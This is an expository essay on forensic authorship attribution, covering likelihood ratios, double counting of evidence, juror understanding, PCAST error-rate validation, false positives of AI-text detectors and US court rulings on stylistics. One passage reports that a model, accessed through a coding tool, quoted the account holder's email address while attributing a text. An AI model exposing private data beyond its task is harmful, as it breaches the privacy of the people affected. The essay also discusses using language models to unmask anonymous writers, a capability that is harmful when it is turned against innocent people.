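Giving a model a list of candidates can make it look more reliable than it is. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it that the author must be one of them. Its accuracy rose from 55 to 76 percent.

However, reviewers could opt out of the public list, and about 16 percent of the reviews came from people who were not on it. Any listed name that the model gave for those 318 or so reviews was wrong. On the remaining reviews, it was right about 90 percent of the time. Someone looking at a single answer cannot tell which group the review belongs to. The list also prevents some correct answers, because a model that follows the instruction cannot name an unlisted reviewer it could otherwise have identified from their writing.

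The detectives would risk the same mistake if they gave the model the names of the eleven people on the night shift. If the list is certain to include the author, the prior odds on the dispatcher are 1 to 10, and a likelihood ratio of 100 gives him a posterior probability of 91 percent. If there is an even chance that the list includes the author, the dispatcher's prior odds fall to 1 to 21 and his posterior probability to 83 percent. If the chance is one in ten, his posterior probability is 48 percent. These figures assume that the ratio is still 100 when the alternative author is someone not on the list, which the detectives would have to check separately.

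### Counting the same fact twice

Investigators can apply Bayes' theorem repeatedly, multiplying the odds by a new ratio for each piece of evidence. This works only if each ratio reflects what the new evidence adds to the evidence already considered. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* describes the expert's task as comparing the probability of the evidence under the prosecution's and the defence's accounts, and notes that there is always other information to consider. A model that has read the whole email may already have used some of that information.

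Suppose the email mentions a broken loading door that only the 51 employees know about. The detectives use this to narrow 10,000 possible authors to 51. They then ask a model, which names the dispatcher, and an analyst puts the likelihood ratio at 100. If the whole ratio came from his spelling and phrasing, his probability would be 67 percent, as before. But suppose the model relied partly on the loading door, which the dispatcher had once mentioned on the forum. Perhaps the door accounts for a factor of 20 and his style for a factor of 5. All 51 employees know about the door, so the factor of 20 doesn't distinguish him from the others. Only the factor of 5 remains, and his probability is 9 percent.

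Current models rely on facts of this kind. Desai and colleagues describe a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* in which the reviewer wrote, "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named the right person and gave three deciding factors: his description of himself, his specialist view of a debate about income and happiness, and his British spelling combined with slightly non-native syntax. An editor who already knew that the reviewer studied wellbeing would learn less from the model's answer than its accuracy suggests.

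Checking the model's explanation does not solve this. When Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check factual claims in explanations from four models, it found support for about 96 percent of those it could assess. But even a true claim may repeat what a jury has already heard from another witness. Desai and colleagues also found that Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation cited references to earlier work, and less often when it focused on the layout of a review. So the answers most likely to be correct may also overlap most with what an investigator already knows.

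Methods designed for court are meant to exclude subject matter. LambdaG works on texts in which software has masked the content words and left the grammatical ones, so that two people do not look alike merely because they both write about trucks. Lermen and colleagues point out that authorship research generally treats a shared topic as something to control for. Their own system relies on content, which makes sense for finding a suspect because detectives can check a biographical detail. But if a prosecutor presents that detail to the jury and then presents the model's answer as further proof, the jury may count the same evidence twice.

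Asking the same model again does not provide independent evidence either. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and that answer was right for 310 of them and wrong for 94. Five matching answers are more encouraging than five different ones, but nobody should multiply the odds once for each answer.

### Should a jury hear the ratio?

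The case for reporting likelihood ratios is that they let experts speak only about their own evidence. An expert who says that the dispatcher "probably" wrote the email must have assumed prior odds, which depend on alibis, motives and other matters for the jury to weigh. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* makes the same criticism of experts who report an "identification", since this amounts to a probability of 1. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales all support using likelihood ratios.

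Lund and Iyer argue that the theory behind likelihood ratios "applies only to personal decision making", a claim that Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) quote and dispute in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. On this view, experts may use ratios to form their own opinions but have no general justification for giving them to someone else to use. The worry seems reasonable where a ratio depends heavily on an expert's judgment about which texts or people to use for comparison. That would be a reason to show the jury those choices, but reporting only an "identification" would hide them even more.

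A more practical objection is that jurors will misunderstand the likelihood ratio. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers that tested how people respond to these ratios. In many of the experiments, participants gave their odds before and after the expert evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the ratio a person effectively used. People nearly always gave the evidence less weight than the expert's ratio called for. When experimenters presented a ratio of one million, the median participant often behaved as if it were less than ten.

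Evidence on the prosecutor's fallacy is mixed. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked members of the public to judge written interpretations of forensic evidence. Among those given a numerical likelihood ratio, 86 percent accepted at least one fallacious interpretation, compared with 26 percent of those given a verbal phrase such as "moderately strong" support. But the fallacious wording closely resembled the numerical testimony, so some people may have missed the difference. Morrison and colleagues found much lower rates, between 2 and 17 percent, in experiments where participants stated their own odds.

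Describing the strength of evidence in words also causes errors. In one experiment, 64 percent of people who heard that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution treated it as evidence for the defence, compared with 13 percent of those who saw a number instead. Verbal scales can also hide the importance of prior odds. On a scale based on European guidance, a likelihood ratio of 100 counts as "moderately strong" support, but if 10,000 people were equally likely to have written the email before that evidence was considered, it leaves a 99 percent chance that somebody other than the person named wrote it.

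An explanation from the expert may not solve the problem. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony with or without an explanation. Excluding people who began with even odds, for whom the correct answer and the fallacy look the same, 3 percent of those who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 0.7 percent of those who didn't. The fallacy appeared in 13 percent of answers with the explanation and 17 percent without it, a difference the researchers did not regard as evidence of an improvement.

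Some of this apparent misunderstanding may be sensible doubt. In the same experiment, people who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave the ratio more weight. Thompson and Newman's participants likewise gave a ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint. A juror who hears that an email is a million times more probable if the dispatcher wrote it than if someone else did might reasonably wonder whether the analyst had mixed up two files. If such a mistake would produce a false match once in a thousand cases, the evidence cannot support a ratio of much more than 1,000, whatever the software calculates.

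## What testing should a method pass before anyone relies on it?

Error rates, including how often analysts mix up files, have to come from validation, which means testing a method on cases with known answers under conditions like those of the case at hand. A judge weighing an error rate under *Daubert* also needs to know who measured it and on what texts. US courts have often admitted forensic evidence without this information. According to *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence*, the accuracy of most forensic methods they have admitted cannot be reliably estimated from scientific tests.

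One reason is that no *Daubert* factor is decisive, and an appeals court will reverse a judge's decision to admit an expert only if the judge abused their discretion. Another is that courts had admitted fingerprint and handwriting evidence for decades before *Daubert*, so a judge who excluded it would have had to depart from a long line of rulings.

Judges who did hear an error rate sometimes accepted a poor estimate. In *United States v. Baines* (2009), a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. A federal appeals court upheld the use of the fingerprint evidence. But the figure counted only mistakes that somebody had uncovered, so examiners may have made more.

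### Two kinds of validity

In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do to strengthen forensic evidence. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), covers methods that compare a trace with a sample from a possible source. PCAST evaluated methods for comparing DNA, fingerprints, bullets, shoeprints and bitemarks, among others. It did not evaluate authorship analysis, but it intended its criteria to apply to any such comparison method, including those not yet developed.

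A method has foundational validity if studies have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate it is, and the results are good enough for its intended use. Repeatable means that an examiner gets the same result again from the same samples, and reproducible means that different examiners agree. A method has validity as applied if, in the individual case, the expert is able to use it reliably, actually did so, and claims no more than the studies support. PCAST matched these two kinds of validity to separate requirements in Rule 702.

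A sound method can fail if the analyst knows beforehand which answer is wanted. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) describes a 2004 call from London's anti-terrorism police, who said they were holding a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written a particular document. Grant therefore knew what the police wanted him to find before he had read a page, and he now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began. A detective would repeat the mistake by telling a chatbot that the dispatcher is the main suspect and then asking who wrote the email.

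PCAST called a method objective if its steps are defined so precisely that a machine, or a person using little judgment, could carry them out. Testers can then check each step. Fingerprint comparison is subjective, because examiners decide which features to use and how similar they must be. PCAST argued that a subjective method needs black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples and researchers count the wrong answers, without needing to know how the examiners reached them. In one such study, by the FBI, 169 examiners judged pairs of fingerprints from a set of 744 pairs.

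A language model is software, but nobody has specified the steps it follows to get from an email to a name, so it needs the same kind of test as a fingerprint examiner.

### From a count of errors to an upper bound

A method's false-positive rate is the share of non-matching cases in which it reports a match. A study can only estimate this rate, and a small study may find no errors by luck. PCAST therefore recommended telling juries the upper bound of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the highest rate reasonably compatible with the study's results.

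If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

A method that makes no errors in 100 tests could still have an error rate of 3 percent. After 10 tests without an error, the rate could be as high as 26 percent. To show that a method gives a false match less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester would need about 3,000 independent tests with no false matches.

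The table gives PCAST's figures for three black-box studies. The FBI and a crime laboratory in Miami-Dade County, Florida, each did one on fingerprints. The third, from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, tested firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a cartridge.

| Study | False positives | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
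| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Ames, firearms | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

These rates exclude comparisons that examiners called inconclusive. The Ames study had 735 of these among the pairs from different guns, and counting them would have lowered the best estimate to 1 in 99. PCAST excluded them because prosecutors rarely use an inconclusive result against anyone. It gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. The method's error rate over all tests is 1 percent, even though every match it reports is wrong.

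PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid, though with a false-positive rate higher than many jurors would expect. Firearms analysis fell short because only one suitable study existed, and no scientific journal had published it. Many earlier firearms studies were poorly designed, and PCAST found signs that they had underestimated the false-positive rate by a factor of at least 100. In some of them, examiners matched bullets to a set of guns that always included the right ones, so they could reach some answers by elimination. A test in which a model chooses among eleven night-shift workers, one of whom always wrote the text, has the same flaw.

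### Objections and later developments

Prosecutors and forensic examiners objected. Kaminar, in a Texas prosecutors' journal, pointed out that accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an individual examiner's mistakes, but colleagues could not verify results in the studies, so the error rate in practice should be lower. The FBI study supports this. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second opinion would have caught all six. But a second opinion is not independent if the colleague already knows the first examiner's conclusion.

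Kaminar also noted that PCAST had missed a calculation error in one fingerprint study. The Miami-Dade result is open to dispute because 35 of its 42 errors appeared to be clerical. Without those, the upper bound would be 1 in 73. However, a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison, so a laboratory should leave such errors out only if it can show that it would catch them.

Kaminar's broadest objection is that these studies measure the errors of the examiners who took part, not of the method. This is hard to accept for a subjective method, which consists mostly of the examiner's judgment. In an addendum to its report, PCAST repeated that the only way to validate such a method is to see how often examiners get the right answer. The Department of Justice disagreed in a 2021 statement, denying that black-box studies of PCAST's design are the only way to establish an error rate.

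The FBI and the Ames Laboratory ran a second firearms study with 173 examiners, who wrongly matched fewer than 1 percent of the pairs from different guns. That figure doesn't count inconclusive answers as errors, and statisticians still disagree about whether it should. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered this research and ruled that an examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun.

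The International Organization for Standardization has since completed ISO 21043, a standard for forensic work from the recovery of an item to the final report. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. The standard sets requirements for how laboratories work but no maximum error rate, so a judge cannot tell from a laboratory's compliance how often a particular method is wrong.

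### One false alarm in 9,687

Some of the lowest error rates in authorship research come from tests of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This is a simpler question than which person wrote it, but a school relies on the answer when it accuses a student of submitting AI writing. Desai and colleagues ran several systems on 9,687 English documents that they were confident people had written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI prose, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model released in November 2026, flagged one.

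The upper bounds on the false-positive rate are about 0.03 percent (1 in 3,200) for Pangram and 0.05 percent (1 in 2,000) for Carbon. The difference of one document is too small to show which system is better. Both results would easily meet PCAST's minimum requirement of a false-positive rate below 5 percent.

The researchers then tested Carbon on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, and Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of those, or about four. If Carbon's true flag rate had been 0.05 percent, the chance of four or more flags would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The flag rate rose more for other models, from 0.1 percent of the older documents to 3.4 percent of the newer articles for Claude Opus 5.5, and from about 2 percent to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a higher effort setting.

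The upper bound did not predict this because it accounts only for luck in choosing test documents from one collection, not for differences between that collection and other kinds of documents. Testing another 10,000 documents from the same sources would have made the first bound tighter but no more accurate for the news articles. Anyone who applies a published error rate to a new case should therefore check how closely the test texts resemble the text in question before considering how many there were.

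The choice of documents affected even the first figure. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of the original collection's 11,689 documents labelled fully human from the false-positive test, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation or other contamination. Carbon was right on 99.7 percent of the full collection, which implies about 35 false alarms, nearly all of them among the excluded documents. Excluding them is reasonable when studying writing that is certainly human, but a school that checks essays in Spanish, or essays by students who use translation software, would need the false-positive rate for documents like those excluded.

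Some of the flags on the news articles may be correct, because the researchers used Pangram's labels as the answer and nobody independently established who wrote the articles. In the earlier tests, Pangram detected about 97 percent of fully AI-generated documents. If it did equally well on the news, the 188 articles it labelled AI imply a true total of about 194, so it would have mislabelled about six AI articles as human. Carbon's four flags could all be among those six. Mislabelled articles could explain most of the 28 or so that Opus 5.5 flagged only if Pangram missed far more than usual.

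The 0.5 percent therefore measures how often two detectors disagree, and Carbon's true false-positive rate on current news could be higher or lower. To measure the true rate, researchers would need new articles from writers they had watched at work or whose drafts they could inspect.

### Can authorship analysis set the example?

Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, argue that validity testing and measured error rates are the *Daubert* factors that best guarantee reliability, and that authorship attribution can be a model for how to do the testing. Signed texts are plentiful, so a tester can remove the names and check thousands of answers. Bitemark analysis is harder to test because someone has to make the bite marks. Academic competitions have also tested authorship software for more than a decade, with the organizers withholding the correct answers.

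Language models make such tests even easier to run. Desai and colleagues compared how well 72 models could tell human writing from AI writing. But Ainsworth and Juola's approach works best when the method stays the same long enough to be worth testing, and Anthropic alone released five Claude models between September 1 and November 9, 2026. PCAST wanted several studies by separate groups, preferably in peer-reviewed journals, but by the time two groups had published studies of one model, most users would have switched to another.

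A laboratory can avoid this by downloading an open model and keeping an exact copy. The only open model in Desai and colleagues' naming tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was by far the worst at naming authors, so a laboratory that wants a fixed method may for now have to accept a less accurate one.

Grant argues that the field should validate protocols for answering particular case questions, not systems or general approaches. He compares authorship analysis to working out what the weather was like on a particular day in the Middle Ages. Nobody can check the answer directly, so the best anyone can do is show that the method works on days with known weather. But the climate has changed, and a model that does well on modern weather may fail on medieval weather. Validation data therefore have to be as similar as possible to the case.

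For the depot, the question might be whether the dispatcher or another employee wrote a threatening 120-word email. The protocol would specify whose writing the analyst collects, how much, what the model is given, and how strong a result must be before the analyst reports it. Someone would then run the whole procedure on similar emails by known authors. A vendor's statement that its model identifies 56 percent of reviewers would not substitute for this test.

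Because comparable threats are scarce, the test may be small. Suppose an analyst finds 40 with known authors, and the protocol attributes none of them to the wrong person. The upper bound on its rate of false attributions is still about 7 percent, far worse than Carbon's 0.05 percent on 9,687 documents. But the 7 percent figure is more useful because it comes from the right kind of text. Analysts should decide what counts as similar before seeing how the method performs. Otherwise, they might widen the test set until the bound looks respectable, or pick comparison texts that suit the result they already have.

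Grant's approach is better suited to a changing model because the model is only one part of the protocol. When a new version comes out, testers repeat the same test with the same emails and the same rule for reporting a result. Until they do, the new version has no known error rate.

### What a study of a language model would have to fix

Builds of a model that share a name can perform differently. Desai and colleagues tested two builds of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from September and October, on the same 860 documents. The September build was right about who wrote the prose 81 percent of the time, and the October build 74 percent. Results can also depend on how users reach the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through a direct connection. In an early run, the coding tool also quoted the account holder's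 email address while attributing a text that person had written. A study should therefore record the build, the settings and how the model was accessed, and make sure that the model receives only the text and the instructions.

The prompt also needs to be the same in testing and in use. In another experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in about 5,500 documents. It wrongly credited 23 percent of the human ideas to an AI when simply asked the question, but 2 percent when a longer prompt defined the terms and asked for structured reasoning. A detective who writes their own prompt therefore cannot rely on an error rate measured with a different one.

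The test texts should match the case in type and length. For the depot email, the study should use short, angry messages, some from people trying to disguise their writing, rather than conference reviews. It should also include writers with different first languages and levels of education, because an average error rate can hide a high rate for one group.

The study must also specify the possible authors. Many test texts should come from people who are not on the candidate list or whom the model has never encountered, because innocent forum users are most at risk in these cases. The wrong candidates should resemble the suspect in job, region and opinions. The number of writers matters as well as the number of texts. Desai and colleagues' 398 private reviews came from only six people, so they are far from 398 independent tests, and the formula for the upper bound would give a misleadingly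 low figure.

Before testing, the researchers need a rule for "don't know" answers, including refusals and names given with little confidence. They should publish the number of right, wrong and withheld answers, both for texts by the suspect and for texts by others. Readers can use those figures to calculate PCAST's rate or, by including the withheld answers, a likelihood ratio. The counts would also show whether a method rarely answers. If it names the suspect in 1 percent of the texts he wrote and in 1 percent of those he didn't, it seldom accuses anyone, but naming him is no evidence that he wrote a text.

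Finally, the people who run the study should have no stake in the result. Most of the researchers in Desai et al. work at universities, but one works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, and the news test treated Pangram's labels as the correct answers. They disclose these affiliations, and nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but a court should want a second group to replicate them. PCAST also wanted other scientists to have access to the data, but a vendor may train the next version of its language model on any texts that become public. Researchers could keep the texts secret until the study is finished, then release them and collect new ones for the next version.

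## How have courts treated expert testimony about who wrote a text?

The authorship experts in the best-known US cases had no such test to cite. They practised forensic stylistics, in which an expert attributes authorship by judging which habits of spelling, wording and layout two sets of texts share. Judges have often compromised by letting the expert show the jury what the texts have in common but not say that the same person wrote them. This compromise developed through prosecutions over threatening letters, and James Fitzgerald of the FBI was the expert in two of them.

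### Clifford: misspellings without an expert

In 1982 prosecutors charged Russell Clifford, the former police chief of Saltsburg, Pennsylvania, with mailing hand-printed threatening letters to his successor, Charles Sharon. They also had cursive letters to town officials that bore Clifford's signature. Both sets contained the misspellings "figuar" and "explodsives", shortened "Charles" to "Chas." and ran paragraphs together without indents. The prosecutors wanted to show jurors these similarities without calling an expert.

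An FBI analyst had compared the letters and reported a "strong likelihood" that Clifford wrote the threats. She added in her report that the bureau provided such results "for investigative assistance only". The trial judge ordered a hearing on the method anyway. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist who worked for the FBI, explained that he looked up each misspelling in a count of more than a million words of printed English and treated it as distinctive if it did not appear.

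That is a weak test, because editors remove misspellings from novels and newspapers. A misspelling could be common in private letters and still be missing from the count. Simmons (1982), the judge in *United States v. Clifford*, also noticed that the envelopes of the threats had "Chestnut St" where Clifford's own printed samples had "Chesnu St". Miron gave this difference little weight because he would not expect a street name to appear in the count. Simmons concluded that the result depended on how much weight the analyst gave each feature, and that ordinary jurors could not judge that weighting. He kept the signed letters out of the trial, with or without expert testimony.

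The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed the trial judge in 1983. Judge Hunter noted that the prosecutors had never offered an expert, so the trial judge's worries about a new science were misplaced. The similarities only had to make authorship more probable, not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt on their own. Jurors could read both sets of letters and weigh them with the other evidence, as an earlier jury had done when a ransom note and a defendant's letter to a parole board both contained the misspelling "approuch".

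Under this ruling, a prosecutor who had established that the dispatcher wrote the forum posts could show them to jurors beside the depot email without calling a linguist. Howald (2008) objects in *Authorship Attribution under the Rules of Evidence* that the rules for establishing who wrote a document rely on a layperson's ability to judge the technique, although the techniques law enforcement specialists use are often untested.

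### Van Wyk: the features but not the name

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Roy Van Wyk with sending threats between 1993 and 1998. Fitzgerald examined 22 letters, some known to be Van Wyk's and some anonymous. Fitzgerald had no degree in linguistics, but he had analyzed texts for the FBI for about five years and had worked on the Unabomber case.

Fitzgerald sorted the letters by whether their author was known and whether they were typed or handwritten, then read them all to get a "feel" for the writing. He color-coded the punctuation and spelling, the threats, the interesting phrases, and words that people often confuse, such as "your" and "you're". He then made a chart showing which usages were correct and which idiosyncratic. Two other law enforcement officers reviewed the results, but nobody outside the FBI did. Fitzgerald concluded that Van Wyk had written all the anonymous letters.

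In *United States v. Van Wyk*, the defence objected that the method was subjective and had no measurable standards, and that jurors could compare the letters themselves. The judge, Bassler (2000), largely agreed with the objection about reliability. Neither Fitzgerald nor the prosecutors could give an error rate, say how much writing the method needed, or point to meaningful peer review. The prosecutors found one publication on the method, by the linguist Gerald McMenamin, and Bassler could not tell whether it was "merely self-legitimized".

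Bassler barred Fitzgerald, an FBI agent, from naming the author, partly because jurors might give an agent's opinion more weight than the method deserved. But he let Fitzgerald point out similarities and say how often he had seen each feature. Bassler took this approach from handwriting cases, including the prosecution of Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing. The judge in that case saw a great difference between describing similarities and concluding that the same person wrote both documents, because nobody had tested whether such conclusions were right.

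Bassler also excluded the part of Fitzgerald's analysis that drew on Van Wyk's history and on information about the four women who received the letters. Bassler thought Fitzgerald was assuming that Van Wyk was the aggressor and concluding from this that he wrote the letters, when whether he was the aggressor depended on whether he wrote them. The jury had already heard about Van Wyk's past, and an expert opinion based on it would have made them count it twice.

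### Zajac: what the judge let in

The next case concerned a pipe bomb that exploded in Salt Lake City in 2006 and two bombings in Illinois. Police in Salt Lake City and in the Illinois towns of Hinsdale and Downers Grove had received one-page letters about the bombings. Fitzgerald said that one person had written all three letters "with a likelihood bordering on certainty", the top of a six-step scale. He did not try to show that the defendant, Thomas Zajac, was that person, but if other evidence tied Zajac to one letter, Fitzgerald's opinion would tie him to the other two.

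By then Fitzgerald had a master's degree in linguistics and had worked on 3,000 to 4,000 cases, though he had compared documents for common authorship in only 50 or 60. He noted that all three letters followed standard grammar, began some sentences with "And", criticized the police, made a threat and mentioned an earlier bombing. Two of the letters used an asterisk to mark a footnote. He called this very unusual because it appeared in only two of more than 2,500 documents in an FBI database of threats that he had designed.

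William Eggington, who chaired the linguistics department at Brigham Young University, testified for the defence that Fitzgerald had looked only for features that supported his conclusion. The Hinsdale letter used "would" three times and the others never did. The Downers Grove letter used "we" for its writer, while the other two used "I". Eggington also objected that Fitzgerald had known too much about the case before starting, including that a fingerprint from the Salt Lake City bomb had been identified as Zajac's.

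Waddoups (2010), in *United States v. Zajac*, went through the proposed testimony item by item:

| What Fitzgerald wanted to tell the jury | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One person wrote the letters | Barred | No support for reaching that conclusion from three documents |
| The Downers Grove letter resembles the Salt Lake City letter | Barred | Too wide a gap between the few similarities and the opinion |
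| The Hinsdale and Salt Lake City letters share phrases, usage and themes | Allowed | Seven similar phrases in two short letters, and a careful comparison might help the jury |
| The writer is a native English speaker in their mid-thirties or older | Barred | Too little information |
| The envelopes resemble one another | Barred | The shared features are standard, and the police chiefs are addressed differently |

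The judge was less consistent in assessing evidence of how common the features were. He rejected the asterisk count, with good reason, because he did not know who had chosen the letters in the database, or how, and because a collection of threats does not show how people ordinarily write. But he accepted Fitzgerald's experience, without a count, as a basis for saying that people rarely begin sentences with "And". That experience came from a career spent reading many of the same kinds of letters, and the judge noted that Fitzgerald had pointed to none that focused on this feature. He left the defence to challenge the claim in cross-examination.

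By giving up the conclusion, the prosecutors also avoided a difficult question. Eggington had cited research suggesting that an analyst needs at least five documents to attribute authorship accurately. Waddoups replied that this applied to naming an author, not to describing similarities. That is true, but a similarity between two letters matters to the jury only if it helps to show who wrote them.

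### What a list of similarities leaves out

The compromise keeps the least supported claim from the jury. A trained reader can also notice details that jurors would miss, and the other side can call its own expert to list the differences. These are advantages over letting a witness say "bordering on certainty" with no error rate.

A shared feature is strong evidence only if it is rare, and jurors can't tell how rare it is by comparing the two texts. Suppose the depot email and the dispatcher's forum posts both begin sentences with "And", and the dispatcher always writes this way. If 40 percent of comparable writers also do so, the likelihood ratio for this feature is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the depot's 51 employees were equally likely authors before considering this feature, the probability that the dispatcher wrote the email rises from 2 percent to about 5 percent. If only 1 percent of comparable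 writers do so, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises to 67 percent.

A second problem arises when experts can choose which features to report. Suppose an analyst checks for 500 independent habits, each found in 5 percent of people's writing. Two texts by different people will share an average of 500 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.25 of these habits, and about 71 percent of such pairs will share at least one. The analyst can then truthfully tell the jury that only one writer in twenty has the shared habit. Unless the analyst also reports how many habits did not match, jurors cannot tell that such a coincidence was likely.

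A feature may also have an ordinary explanation. In *Van Wyk*, Fitzgerald treated "don;t" in the typed letters as unique to the writer. Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, points out that the handwritten letters had a normal "don't". On a typewriter, the writer had to press the shift key to get an apostrophe, and novice typists often forgot to, so "don;t" may have been a common mistake.

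Bassler tried to account for how rare each feature was by letting Fitzgerald say how often he had seen it. Chaski objects that this relies only on the expert's personal experience. Bassler's reason for barring Fitzgerald's conclusion also applies to the list of similarities. If jurors are likely to overvalue an FBI agent's opinion, they may also overvalue his choice of similarities, and they can easily guess his conclusion because the prosecution called him. The compromise would be much sounder if experts also had to report the differences and support any claim that a feature is unusual with a count from comparable writing.

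### The other US cases

Many scholars had written about the best-known rulings, but Dundon (2023), in *‘A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law’?*, found that none had tried to trace the whole line of US cases on forensic stylistics, and set out to do so. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, covers both stylistics and computational methods, and lists nine reported decisions after *Van Wyk* that involved linguists and disputed writing. The list is incomplete. It leaves out *Zajac*, which Selznick cites elsewhere, and many trial judges never publish their rulings. In six of the nine cases a linguist's trial testimony, or testimony in a challenge to a conviction, was at stake:

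| Case | Dispute | What the linguist could tell the court |
|---|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | Murder prosecution | How an anonymous note compared with the defendant's writing |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (California, 2012) | Contested will | That the person who died had not written a crucial letter |
| *People v. Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Prosecution | Similarities, with a second linguist describing differences |
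| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (Utah, 2019) | Civil suit | An opinion, without restrictions |
| *In re Masters* (California, 2019) | Prisoner's challenge to his conviction | That he had probably not written incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman v. Wright* (Florida, 2020) | Civil suit | That disputed and known documents probably shared an author |

Nine years after *Zajac*, another judge on Waddoups's federal trial court imposed no limits in *Dutcher*. Specialists disagree about what some of these rulings allowed. Selznick disputes Dundon's account of *Kleiman*, arguing that the court let the linguist testify about more than similarities and differences. Selznick also writes that the trial judge in *Clifford* refused to let a linguist testify, but this is doubtful because the appeals court found that nobody had offered one.

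Judges in these cases accepted experts' conclusions about authorship in civil suits and when a prisoner offered them to contest his conviction. In prosecutions, including *Van Wyk* and *Zajac*, they allowed experts only to compare texts. Stylistics works no better in civil cases, so the difference may reflect the greater harm of a wrongful conviction, which a judge can consider when weighing the value of evidence against the risk of unfair prejudice. But the cases are few, come from different states, and do not follow a single rule.

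Courts can also reject a linguist's evidence because it doesn't bear on the question they must decide. In *United States v. Causey* (2022), a linguist would have testified that an undercover agent's messages did not read like those of a 13-year-old. A military appeals court found this irrelevant because the issue was whether the defendant himself had believed he was writing to an adult.

Selznick reports that judges in recent cases have left it to cross-examination to test whether an expert claims too much. That approach looks less secure under the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, and a lawyer who relies on *Dutcher* or *Kleiman* may now have to satisfy the judge that the expert's claims are not overstated before the testimony is admitted.

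### Testing stylistics

Carole Chaski, a linguist who developed a rival computer method and so has an interest in the dispute, tested the features that stylistics experts commonly use. An assistant chose typed writing samples from four women aged about forty and treated one sample as anonymous. Without knowing who wrote it, Chaski compared the samples on each type of feature, and the comparisons repeatedly failed to identify the author. Combining the features identified the right author about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the features carried some information but far too little for near certainty.

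Chaski's experiment covered only four writers, and Selznick notes that the number and length of their writing samples varied, which may have affected the results. Chaski also applied the features in a fixed order and added a statistical test. Practising experts do not work that way, so her experiment does not measure how often someone like Fitzgerald is wrong. Measuring that would require a black-box study of experts, like those done on fingerprint examiners.

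She cites other researchers in support. In *Exploiting stylistic idiosyncrasies for authorship attribution* (2003), Moshe Koppel and Jonathan Schler tested about 100 style markers and reached a best accuracy of 72 percent. Chaski and Middleton (2009), in *Forensic Linguistics*, cite this study as evidence that stylistics has "extremely low accuracy". That is too strong, since 72 percent is well above guessing when there are several candidates, though it still means more than one answer in four was wrong.

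Chaski describes a case in which the two sides hired a total of five linguists, and each linguist used stylistics to support the side that paid them. The linguist Dionysis Goutsos searched a collection of ten million words of American English for some spellings that McMenamin had called odd, including "abit" and "anytime". They were common enough that Goutsos warned against making such judgments without research. In a sworn statement for a California divorce case, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg said that without statistics on how often a feature occurs, nobody can say whether its presence in two texts is good evidence that the same person wrote both.

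McMenamin, a practitioner, replies that someone has to recognize which variations in a person's writing form a pattern before counting them, and that counting too early can make a systematic habit look like chance. Robert Leonard, who also testifies as an expert, describes his work as forming competing hypotheses and testing which best explains the patterns in the texts. Practitioners can now also search large collections of writing to see how rare a feature is, which would answer Nunberg's objection if they chose the right collection and reported what they found.

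Selznick argues that courts should judge stylistics as specialized experience, not as science. A fraud examiner can tell a jury which signs usually point to fraud, and an actuary can estimate an insurer's future losses, although neither is certain. On this view, an expert may also help when the texts are too short for a computer method. The comparison with an actuary is not very close, though, because actual losses eventually show whether the estimate was good, while an expert who attributes an anonymous letter may never find out who wrote it. The expert may therefore work on thousands of cases without learning from mistakes.

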